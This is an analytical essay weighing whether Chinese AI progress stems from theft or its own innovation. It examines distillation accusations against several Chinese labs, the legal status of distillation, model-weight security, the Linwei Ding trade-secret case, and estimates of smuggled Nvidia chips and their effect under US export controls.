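# Is China's AI progress driven more by theft or by its own innovation?

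## What counts as theft and what counts as innovation

Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba build AI models that come within months of the best American ones, and people in both countries disagree about how. US officials and several American AI companies say the Chinese firms rely on stolen secrets, smuggled chips and the answers of American models. Others, including Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang and many machine-learning researchers, give more weight to published methods and to researchers and engineers trained in China. The debate is about frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. It also concerns the capability lag, which is the number of months between the best US model reaching a measured level and a Chinese model matching it.

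Almost everyone who comments on this has something to gain. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete with the firms they accuse. Nvidia sells chips and loses customers to export controls (US rules limiting the sale of advanced chips and chip-making tools to China). The Chinese labs want credit for their work and to stay off American sanctions lists. The two governments are rivals, and the technology analyst Ben Thompson, in Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?*, thinks Beijing promotes free models partly because cheap AI makes Chinese robots and factories more valuable. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, quotes a Chinese expert who called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder". These interests are a good reason to trust records and measurements over announcements, though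 they don't make anyone wrong.

### From fast follower to Kimi K3

Until the end of 2024, the usual Western view was that China was a fast follower, able to reproduce an American advance some months later but unlikely to make one. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download the learned numbers that make it up. R1 appeared to reason about as well as OpenAI's o1, at a reported training cost of roughly $6 million. AI chip stocks fell by more than 10 percent on January 27, according to Law Journal Newsletters (2025), and people spoke of a Sputnik moment. The low cost also raised suspicion. David Sacks, then the White House's lead on AI, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. By 2026, a harsher view was common in Washington. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation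 Campaigns*, for example, accepts that Chinese efficiency was real but argues that it "did not rest on engineering alone".

On July 16, 2026, Moonshot announced Kimi K3, the largest open-weight model to date. It beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 tests that Moonshot chose to publish. Using a broader index, the blogger scaling01 (2026) put the capability lag at 4.4 to 5.3 months in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Within a week, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused Moonshot of "stealing proprietary US technology", including the answers of Anthropic's Fable 5. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) collected the replies. Several researchers called the charge political or reckless, and a Moonshot employee joked that the company must have trained a frontier model in the 15 days since Fable's release, though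 scaling01 counts 37 days. The short gap is a good argument against the idea that Moonshot built K3 from the ground up on Fable's answers but, because of how training works, a weak one against the claim that Moonshot used them late in training.

### How a frontier model is made

A model starts as a file of random numbers, called weights. In pre-training, the first and largest phase of training, software feeds the model text from a dataset of trillions of words, and the model has to predict the next token (roughly a short word or part of one). After each batch of predictions, the software adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct tokens more likely. The resulting base model contains a great deal of knowledge and writes fluently, but it makes a poor assistant because it may well follow a question with another question instead of an answer.

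Two later training phases make the model useful. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate selected good answers that people or other models have written. In reinforcement learning (RL), it tries tasks itself, such as writing a program that must pass a set of tests, and each success makes the behavior that led to it more likely. RL doesn't need answers to imitate, but it does need many tasks and a reliable way to score every attempt, and labs spend heavily on building these.

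AI progress depends on ideas, data, compute (the computing power for training and running models, which comes mostly from advanced chips) and people who know how to combine them. China can get each of these from abroad, but what it gets depends a good deal on the route.

A thief who copies a model's weights can run and modify the model without the team, the months of research or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into it, as Helen Toner explained in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026). Toner, who heads a Georgetown University research center and once sat on OpenAI's board, estimates the file for a leading model at several terabytes. Algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods for training better models or training them more cheaply, are far smaller. One may fit in a single sentence, which an engineer can remember and take to a new job.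 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, is among those who expect China to depend on such secrets.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The outputs can serve as good answers for SFT. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) points out that the stronger model can also grade the weaker one's attempts during RL. Labs routinely distill their own models; Google makes its small Gemini Flash models this way. Distillation is unauthorized when it breaks the provider's terms or access limits, and US officials call this adversarial or malicious distillation. A distiller never sees the weights and still needs a base model to train, so distillation can't copy a whole model. It lets a lab skip or shorten expensive parts of the work, mostly in the later phases. So a window of 15 or 37 days does not rule out distillation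 by Moonshot, which could also have drawn on older American models.

Chip smuggling is a separate case. It violates export controls and gives a lab computing power, but it doesn't provide the knowledge to make a model, so the lab still needs the ideas and the people.

The last category is published papers and open weights, which everyone uses and which are neither stolen nor homegrown. Google researchers described distillation for neural networks in a public paper in 2015, so the technique at the center of the dispute is itself freely available American research. According to Stratechery, the American company Thinking Machines in turn relied on Chinese models to get its own reinforcement learning started. A large part of any lab's progress, in either country, belongs in this category, which a choice between theft and innovation leaves out.

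### Whether copying happened, and how much it mattered

People often confuse whether Chinese labs copied with how much copying sped up China's progress. A log of suspicious accounts can show whether labs copied, but it provides very little evidence of how much copying helped, because nobody can observe how fast China would have progressed without it.

Suppose, for illustration, that Chinese models trail by five months. If they would trail by seven months without copying, then copying cut the gap by two months. If they would trail by two years without it, copying cut the gap by nineteen months and deserves most of the credit for narrowing it. The same account logs are compatible with either case. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* rightly treats the size of the benefit as the core question. Toner judges that public information does not settle that question,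 though she thinks distillation is unlikely to be the sole or even the primary factor.

The answer may also depend on whether one measures a Chinese model's total ability or its advantage over American open-weight models. Dean Meyer and Konstantine Buhler, whom Thompson quotes, argue that distillation may account for a small share of the total ability but a meaningful share of the advantage, because it shortens the costly final step from a strong base model to a near-frontier one. That seems plausible, and it means that both camps could be right, one about total ability and the other about the advantage.

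If China's AI progress is driven mainly by copying, labs that distill heavily should outperform similar labs that do not. Chinese models should be strongest in the skills that are easiest to copy by querying American models, and should improve more slowly when American companies close the accounts used to do this. Chinese labs' papers should contain little that other labs want to use. If progress is driven mainly by Chinese innovation, outsiders should be able to reproduce the published methods and get the same gains, American labs should adopt some of those methods, and a Chinese lab that does not distill should keep up with those that do.

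ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, may be one such lab. It reportedly barred its researchers from distilling rival models in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). This is probably the closest thing to a natural experiment anyone will get, but one company with its own budget and staff is limited evidence. The capability lag alone is also weaker evidence than people think. Copying would produce a steady lag of a few months, but so could ordinary catching up, which scaling01 notes is easier than going first because the leader shows which direction works.

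### Is distillation theft in law?

Trade-secret law plainly covers the theft of a weights file or a training method, but it is much less clear how it applies to distillation. In May 2026, the trade-secret litigator Sarah Tishler wrote in Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* that she knew of no published decision directly addressing the question, so lawyers argue from related cases.

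A claim for breach of contract may be hard to win. OpenAI's terms forbid using output "to develop models that compete with OpenAI", and Anthropic and Google have similar clauses. A provider would have to prove that a contract exists, that the clause is enforceable, that the defendant agreed to it and that the breach caused damage. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) argues that only the first of these is simple. Its main concern is preemption, the rule that federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that merely recreate a copyright the plaintiff lacks. Appeals courts disagree about how far this rule reaches. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit held that a simple two-party contract is not equivalent to a copyright, so the contract claim survived. In 2022, the Second Circuit ruled against Genius, a website that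 transcribed song lyrics it did not own and tried to use its terms of service to stop Google from copying them. An AI company that does not own its model's answers is in roughly the same position as Genius.

Even a valid clause doesn't bind those who never agreed to it. If a reseller opens the accounts and passes the answers to a Chinese lab, the lab may never have made a contract with anyone, and the provider may have a claim only against the reseller.

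A copyright claim is weaker still, because the provider would have to own the answers, and US copyright requires a human author. The Copyright Office has concluded that even the user's prompts generally do not amount to authorship, Law Journal Newsletters reported in 2025. If anyone owns an answer, it is a user who has contributed enough to it, and OpenAI and Anthropic assign whatever rights they might have to the customer. Henderson and Lemley doubt that copyright protects a model's weights, because an automated process sets them, and a distiller does not copy the weights anyway. The researchers who defended Moonshot in July had the stronger argument on this point.

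Under trade-secret law, the provider must show that the information has value because others do not know it, that the provider took reasonable steps to keep it secret, and that the defendant got it by improper means. Reverse engineering, which means buying a product and studying how it works, is expressly proper. Distillation looks similar, because the provider gives answers to any customer who asks. The best precedent for the provider is *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), in which a bot took more than 43 million quotes from a public insurance website in four days. Each quote was public, yet the Eleventh Circuit held that taking them at a scale no human could match might be improper. Tishler thinks a court could easily extend this to distillation. Sokhansanj disagrees, because Compulife had a proprietary database and alleged that the defendants copied its code, while a distiller receives the same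 kind of answer as any other customer.

Part of their disagreement is about facts. Sokhansanj concedes that the case would change if distillers had obtained a model's full hidden reasoning, which it produces before answering and which providers do not show, but he sees no evidence of this. The Just Security article lists "chain-of-thought processes" among what Chinese labs extracted from Anthropic's Claude. If those were hidden from ordinary customers, Anthropic's position would be much stronger.

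Camilla Hrdy, a law professor, asks whether a clause against reverse engineering in the terms of service can make a lawful act improper, and notes that some courts in trade-secret cases have said yes. Even then, proof would be difficult, because a defendant can say that it collected the answers only to check its own model's work. Tishler wonders how a plaintiff would show that they were used for training instead.

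Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law, the provider or a prosecutor must prove that the defendant had no authorization to access the system or entered a part of it that was closed to them. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that misusing information one may lawfully see is not enough, so a claim based only on a breach of terms will generally fail. The case is stronger if a lab uses fake accounts, especially if it opens them after the provider has banned it. In *United States v. Cuomo*, the Second Circuit upheld convictions of people who entered other people's credentials on a public state website to get protected records. Sokhansanj, who opposes calling distillation theft, considers this law the most promising route, and the Just Security article, which favors sanctions, calls it possibly "a more direct fit" than trade-secret law.

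These opponents agree that the offense is using false names and evading bans to gain access, not learning from a model's answers. "Theft" is therefore the wrong word for distillation under current law, though "fraud" may sometimes be the right one. A lab that bought every answer openly would learn just as much, so we can't judge from the legal label how much distillation has contributed to China's progress.

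### The charge of hypocrisy

American labs trained their models on other people's work, usually without asking. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, after they accused it of downloading pirated copies. When Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of copying its models five months later, much of the public reaction was gleeful, Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*. Elon Musk called Anthropic "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale", but later admitted in court that his own company, xAI, had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models. Henderson and Lemley argue that the labs claim fair use, the doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying, when they train on the public's writing, but use contracts to deny rivals the same defense.

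Anthropic answers that distillation is a legitimate method and that it objects to fake accounts, evasion of its regional limits and the undermining of export controls. The Just Security article adds that authors can sue American labs in American courts, and that Washington has a security interest in keeping these capabilities from the Chinese military, however the labs behaved. This is a decent reply, but it rests the case on fraud and national security and implicitly gives up the claim that a model's answers are the lab's property. The hypocrisy charge is not evidence that Chinese labs did not copy.

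In July 2026, Thompson suggested that Congress declare the collection of training data fair use and, in exchange, bar terms of service that forbid distillation, at least for American companies. Willison (2026), in *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?*, read the proposal partly as an answer to the hypocrisy. Thompson thinks distillation is nearly impossible to stop. American makers of open-weight models now obey the terms and then distill Chinese models that have themselves learned from American ones, and he would rather they distilled the American models directly.

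The obvious objection to Thompson's plan is that frontier labs spend billions on training and recover the money by selling access to abilities that nobody else has. Thompson replies that the leaders can also serve those abilities more cheaply than later entrants, and that revenue from running models will outgrow the cost of training them. He may be right, but if he is wrong, the labs may be unable to fund their next training run. His plan also gives nothing to the authors whose work the labs used.

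## Court cases, security assessments and smuggled chips

Taking a lab's weights or unpublished methods without permission is theft by any definition. If China has done a lot of it, the argument about distillation matters much less. In his 2024 essay *Lock Down the Labs*, Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that China would soon have the most important American methods. The essay is part of *Situational Awareness*, a series on the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can.

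### Aschenbrenner's forecast

Aschenbrenner thinks two things are worth stealing. The first is a model's weights. He conceded that the weights of OpenAI's GPT-4 wouldn't help China much, but with the weights of a model that could itself do AI research, China could put many copies to work and wipe out the American lead. The second is algorithmic secrets, which he thought needed protection years before weights did, since the labs were already inventing the methods that would lead to AGI. He mainly meant reinforcement learning and synthetic data (training text that models write), because he expected the labs to run out of useful human text.

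His argument that secrets matter more than chips rests partly on estimates. He estimates that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year, which comes to about ten over two years and a hundred over four. He guesses that export controls raise the cost of compute for Chinese labs about threefold, so one year's worth of stolen methods would offset the controls. He gives little weight to Chinese talent because he thinks nearly all frontier methods now come from a few American labs that have stopped publishing. Without leaks, he expects those labs to be years ahead.

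He also thought that leaks would be easy. Thousands of people at the labs knew the important secrets, the labs did almost no background checks, and engineers talked at parties in San Francisco. A Chinese lab could simply offer one of them $100 million. Google DeepMind, which he considered perhaps the best protected, rated itself at level 0 on a security scale from 0 to 4. One security expert told him that even if the companies ran a crash security program, China could probably still steal the weights if it made this its top priority. So he wanted the government to step in, with isolated data centers and security clearances for researchers.

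Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness predicted that key breakthroughs would leak within 12 to 24 months, a period that ended in mid-2026. Chinese labs learned to train reasoning models with reinforcement learning and stayed within months of the frontier. Both outcomes fit the prediction, but they don't show that a leak happened, because ordinary catching up could have kept the gap just as small. His assumption that American labs would be years ahead without leaks may have been wrong.

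He also quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who assumed that China was already getting "nightly downloads" of all American AI research. Andreessen offered no evidence for this. His assumption also doesn't fit well with a lag of about five months, though a shortage of chips could explain some of the delay.

### How well the labs could resist

The standard work on stealing model weights is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, an American research organization. It lists 38 methods, which Hogan Lovells' *Picking AI's Brain* summarizes in nine categories. Some are ordinary hacking, such as exploiting a software flaw the lab hasn't fixed or using an employee's stolen password. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* also lists bribery, extortion, getting an agent hired, tampering with suppliers' equipment and, in the most extreme case, armed break-ins.

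RAND sorts attackers into five classes and gives each a matching security level. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 2 should stop professional hackers looking for easy targets. Level 3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders. Level 4 should stop the routine operations of leading state hacking agencies, and level 5 should stop the operations that the most capable states treat as a top priority. A lab can be well protected by normal business standards and still have little chance against Chinese intelligence.

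American labs do not seem to be near level 5. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which sets out what that level would require, reached only its first revision in 2026. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers and weights, a co-leader of an industry-wide task force of about 40 people said it aimed to give US labs the option of level 5 within three years. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) concludes that China and other powers have probably penetrated the labs already. That is a judgment about how easy it would be to get in, and it doesn't identify a stolen model.

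Methods are harder to guard than weights. A lab can watch for a file of several terabytes leaving through a network or on a device, but a person can pass on some methods in a brief conversation or pick them up from a glimpse of a screen. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* lists 44 ways to steal methods. It is somewhat more optimistic about the lower security levels, where the necessary measures are close to good industry practice and most frontier developers "might already be implementing" them. Aschenbrenner was therefore right about the opportunity for theft, but courts and investigators have produced much less evidence that China took it.

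### What Linwei Ding took

The best-documented China-linked theft of AI secrets is the case of Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023, Ding copied more than two thousand pages of confidential files to a personal cloud account, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. The files described Google's TPUs (the AI chips it designs for itself), its systems built on graphics processors, the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, and a custom network card. The list does not include model weights or a method for training a frontier model.

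While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese startup and then founded another, Shanghai Zhisuan. He told investors the company could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. In January 2026, a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, which requires that the thief intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government.

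In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage counts against Ding but kept the theft convictions. In the ruling, quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), Chhabria wrote that there was no sign that Ding's colleagues in China had ties to the government or that Ding meant to give it the secrets. The evidence "merely suggested" that Ding came to want to make money off the Chinese government. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reported that the judge also called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

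On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year in prison minus one day and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). Each theft count carried a maximum of ten years. Ding is appealing. VOA's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) reported that in October the State Department also sanctioned five Chinese entities, including Zhisuan and the startup investor MiraclePlus, for taking part in or supporting the theft.

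Copying did happen, but it probably contributed close to nothing to Chinese AI. Ding's lawyer told the jury that Ding never used, transferred or tried to sell the files, according to Bloomberg's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026). A defense lawyer has an obvious motive to say that, but prosecutors did not show that any Chinese frontier lab had received the files either.

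### What the silence about stolen weights means

No confirmed Chinese theft of an American frontier model's weights appears to be public as of December 2026, but that is only limited evidence that none has occurred. Ding got past Google's security by pasting files into the notes application on a company laptop and saving them as PDFs. Aschenbrenner points out that Ding attracted suspicion mainly by founding a conspicuous startup, a mistake a professional spy would avoid. A lab that discovered a theft would also have commercial reasons to keep quiet, and the government might not want to reveal how it knew.

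The lack of public reports that China has stolen a frontier model's weights is only weak evidence that it hasn't. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that such a theft has happened, and that it would have had a one in four chance of becoming public by now. Hearing nothing should lower their estimate only to about 43 percent.

The silence is stronger evidence about the models that Chinese labs have released. Anyone can download Kimi K3, so an American lab could compare the model's weights with its own and would probably recognize a direct copy. The White House has accused Moonshot of distillation and of getting restricted chips, but not of stealing weights. Stolen weights might still help a lab in private, for example as an unlimited source of answers to train on, but they are a poor explanation for the public models that surprised people in Washington.

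### Technology transfer that breaks no law

In *China's Access to Foreign AI Technology* (2019), written for the Georgetown center that Toner now heads, William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang argue that China's AI development depends on foreign technology and that much of the transfer is legal. Scientists return from American universities, companies invest in foreign startups or open research labs abroad, and officials pay overseas experts to share what they know. Hannas and Chang therefore think that people who focus on spies miss most of what China gets from abroad. They rely heavily on Chinese-language sources, including government plans and material on talent programs that recruit foreign-based experts.

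Ding's application to a talent program in Shanghai, in which he promised to help China reach the international level in computing infrastructure, is the sort of document they have in mind. It also shows the limits of the method, since Ding apparently delivered nothing. Plans and applications show what officials wanted and what applicants promised them, but other evidence is needed to show that a lab built a better model as a result.

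The best objection to the thesis is that it would apply to every country with a serious AI industry. They all learn by hiring people, reading papers and sending students abroad, and American labs employ many researchers who grew up in China. If all of this counts as dependence, the United States depends on foreign technology transfer too. Hannas and Chang are right that China organizes the process more deliberately than most countries do. That is a good reason to look at particular programs, but it doesn't make legally acquired knowledge any less China's own.

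### Smuggled chips

The evidence is much stronger for hardware, because chips have invoices and serial numbers, and smuggling them leaves more traces than copying a file. Researchers usually count different types of chips in H100-equivalents, a unit named after an Nvidia chip that labs have used widely for training.

In the largest prosecution, several employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, are accused of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers with Nvidia chips through a company in Southeast Asia. The indictment explicitly claims that $510 million worth reached China in April and May of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Bloomberg's *US Said to Suspect Nvidia Chips Smuggled to Alibaba Via Thailand* (2026) cites people familiar with the matter who said that the company was Thai and that Alibaba was one of several final customers. No court has yet ruled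 on those claims. The evidence is stronger in a smaller case, where a plea deal supports the figure of 1,776 H100s that a company called Hao Global sent to China.

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other roughly 50,000 may have gone to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

Epoch AI, a research group, added up a dozen such cases and got roughly 282,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The Supermicro and Megaspeed allegations account for nearly nine-tenths of that, so the total would fall sharply if they turned out to be exaggerated. But the total also leaves out any smuggling that went undetected.

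To correct for both problems, Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways and combined the results. The first estimate starts with the known cases, discounts them for false or overstated claims, and then scales them up by assuming that investigators have found about a quarter of all diversion. Epoch AI based that share partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and allows for a range of 10 to 80 percent. The second estimate starts inside China, where selling these chips is legal. It multiplies the number of dealers journalists have found by the volume each probably sells, then adds an allowance for chips that bypass the dealers.

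Epoch AI's blended estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure would be about a third of all the AI compute in China. At the top of the range, China would have smuggled more compute than it bought legally and made at home combined. Earlier estimates by the Center for a New American Security and the newsletter ChinaTalk overlap with this range. Their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent estimates would be, because Epoch AI borrowed part of its method from the Center and ChinaTalk also built on the Center's work.

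The chip analysts at SemiAnalysis give a newer, higher estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). That much power could run about a million H100s, if each needs very roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. This would fall in the upper half of Epoch AI's range, and it includes most of an additional year of smuggling.

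### How much the extra chips helped

The smuggled chips made up about a third of China's compute, which would be worth about two months of progress at the pace of frontier models. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and its own factories, so the smuggled chips multiplied its total by about 1.55. Aschenbrenner thinks that better methods and bigger clusters matter about equally, which together would make the effective compute behind frontier models grow about tenfold a year. At that pace, growing by a factor of 1.55 takes a little over two months. The low end of Epoch AI's range gives about one month and the high end a little over four.

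This calculation is crude because it assumes that every lab got an average share of the chips and used them in the same way. A lab with unusually good access to smuggled chips would gain much more. Still, it gives a sense of scale. Smuggling plausibly keeps the best Chinese labs a few months closer to the frontier, which is a lot when the whole lag is about five months, but it can't explain how they got close to it in the first place.

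The White House says Moonshot was one of the beneficiaries. In the July post that also accused the company of distilling Anthropic's Fable, Michael Kratsios wrote that Moonshot had "acquired GB300-equipped servers" and used GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models" (Quartz, 2026). The GB300 is among Nvidia's most advanced products. Kratsios published no evidence, and the Chinese embassy called the claims "entirely unfounded", according to The Standard's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*. Schwartz reported in *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies' Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations* that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, was formally investigating Chinese firms' access to such chips at the time.

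The accusation is qualified by the word "likely", and the part about Thailand may not describe a crime. Epoch AI noted in April that US rules then generally allowed Chinese companies to rent computing power outside China, subject to some restrictions on use and checks against sanctions lists. If Moonshot trained K3 on rented chips in Thailand, American hardware helped it, but this was not necessarily smuggling.

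### The argument over export controls

Officials in the Biden administration, which began the broad chip controls in October 2022, argued that training frontier models takes enormous numbers of advanced chips and that such models have military uses. China could not make enough good chips itself, so they expected that cutting off the supply would slow it down. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the United States should keep as large a lead as possible in advanced chips.

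Jensen Huang has long argued that the controls backfire. In May 2025, he called them a failure and said that they had given talented Chinese companies both the motivation and the government support to develop faster. After the accusations against Moonshot, he argued for embracing Chinese AI instead of banning it, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3*.

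Huang also used to deny that Nvidia's best chips were reaching China illegally. But on December 3, 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee, with regret, that smugglers do seem to be moving computers built with Nvidia's chips, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He maintained that Nvidia follows the rules but can't control where its chips go once other companies have built them into servers. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. Huang testified that Nvidia first became suspicious when Megaspeed would not let Nvidia's staff inspect some servers still in their boxes, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026).

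The admission weakens Huang's older argument. If Chinese labs advanced partly on Nvidia chips they were not supposed to have, their success doesn't show that they can do without those chips. Epoch AI also found that smuggled chips could sell for one and a half to two times what the server makers charged, which buyers would be unlikely to pay if Chinese chips were just as good and easy to get. Huang may still be right about the long run, because a protected home market could help Chinese chipmakers catch up in the 2030s, but nobody can test that yet. For current models, it seems more likely that the controls slowed Chinese labs and that smuggling undid part of the effect.

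Washington has since closed the rental route, at least on paper. A rule in force since November 19, 2026, requires exporters to get a license if they know that advanced chips will go into a data center, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. The threshold, given in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), works out at about 750 H100s, far too few to train a frontier model in a reasonable time. Data centers that already serve such customers have until February 17, 2027, to get a license. The rule also requires licenses for shipments to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies.

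The same rule formally scraps most of a Biden-era regulation from January 2025, including its export category for model weights. The Trump administration had already declined to enforce that regulation. The administration has also allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, which is a generation behind its best chips, and the head of BIS pressed staff to approve those sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. So Chinese labs can now buy some powerful American chips openly, but renting better ones abroad has become much harder. SemiAnalysis expects them to respond by training more models inside China, which would make both the licensed H200s and the smuggled chips more valuable to them.

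## Training on American models' answers: records and experiments

American companies and officials complain about distillation more than any other kind of copying. The companies can support the complaint with their servers' records of questions and answers, so there is much better evidence that Chinese labs distilled American models than that they stole weights. But there is little evidence that distillation explains much of their progress.

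### The accusations

The complaints began within days of R1's release in January 2025. OpenAI, according to Interconnects, accused DeepSeek of extracting the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models, and Sacks repeated the accusation for the White House. In April 2025, the House Select Committee on China concluded in *DeepSeek Unmasked* that DeepSeek had very likely used unlawful distillation.

On February 12, 2026, OpenAI told Congress in a memo that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American models, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026). Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* reported more than 16 million exchanges between Claude models and about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. It identified the labs through IP addresses, request data and, in some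 cases, information from other companies that had seen the same users.

In April, Kratsios's White House office issued memo NSTM-4, which accused foreign entities, mostly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American models. In June, Anthropic added Alibaba to its list of companies accused of distillation, citing 28.8 million interactions in six weeks. In July, Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5 to make K3, but he did not explain how the government knew, according to Johnson (2026) in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*.

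The broadest accusation came on September 8, when the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint cybersecurity advisory on industrial-scale distillation (2026). It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies wrote that these firms used resellers and false identities to get around access limits, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The advisory calls distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the firms' AI strategy.

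These accounts are probably not all invented, since several American companies with separate logs describe similar behavior, and Anthropic gives specific counts. There is less support for the claim that distillation is "core". The agencies wrote that the scale and sophistication of the campaigns "indicate" this, but those are measures of effort, and a lab can put a lot of effort into something that improves its models only a little.

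### How much text the labs collected

To estimate how much text Anthropic's counts represent, Nathan Lambert, the American researcher who writes Interconnects, assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. For comparison, *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, cites an Epoch AI estimate that DeepSeek used 6.4 billion tokens in all of R1's supervised fine-tuning.

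| Lab | Exchanges with Claude | Tokens, on Lambert's assumption | Compared with R1's fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | 1.5 to 3.8 billion | 0.2 to 0.6 times |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | 34 to 85 billion | 5 to 13 times |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | 130 to 325 billion | 20 to 51 times |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 288 to 720 billion | 45 to 113 times |

DeepSeek's detected share of the exchanges in Anthropic's February disclosure was smaller than the dataset used to fine-tune R1. CNAS is therefore wrong about DeepSeek when it writes that, even divided among the three labs, the volume of tokens exceeds R1's fine-tuning data "by orders of magnitude". Lambert expected DeepSeek's exchanges to have a negligible effect on whichever later model it used them for. That may slightly understate the effect of up to 3.8 billion tokens, if all of them were good worked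 solutions. But DeepSeek used some of the requests to have Claude grade other answers, and others to get politically safe replies to sensitive questions, so the useful part was probably much smaller.

For Moonshot, MiniMax and Alibaba, the amounts are large enough to matter. Lambert helped build Olmo 3, an American open model whose fine-tuning set had about 20 billion tokens, and he thinks a set ten times as large would be reasonable. But the companies' amounts are tiny next to the trillions of tokens used in pre-training, so Claude's answers can't have supplied most of the knowledge in these models.

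Volume is also a crude measure. Labs use many of these tokens to clean or rewrite data they already have, and only a fraction ends up in training. Researchers have also often found that training on a stronger model's answers unexpectedly makes the student model worse. But Anthropic's figures cover only the campaigns it detected on its own models, so the total volume may be higher.

### Do the dates fit?

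The three agencies wrote that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, which it built on V3. V3 came out in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. At least eight of the twelve American models, including Claude 3.7, Grok 4 and GPT-5, came out after R1, so DeepSeek can't have used them to train the original R1.

The agencies may have meant later versions, since DeepSeek kept updating both models under the same names. Claude 3.7 and the Gemini 2.5 previews came out early enough for DeepSeek to use their answers in the R1 update of May 28, 2025, but Claude Sonnet 4 came out only six days before that update. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared about two weeks before V3.1 in August, which left little time to train on their answers, but DeepSeek could easily have used them for V3.2, released in December. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out on September 29,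 so V3.2 is the only version that could plausibly have been trained on its answers.

This reading accounts for most of the list but not the agencies' dates, because GPT-5, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 didn't exist in mid-2025. Most likely, someone carelessly put a list covering all of 2025 under a heading for its first half. The accusation could still be true, but the advisory is poor evidence about the R1 that shook the stock market. Little on the list is relevant to that model beyond GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the list omits o1, the reasoning model that R1 appeared to match.

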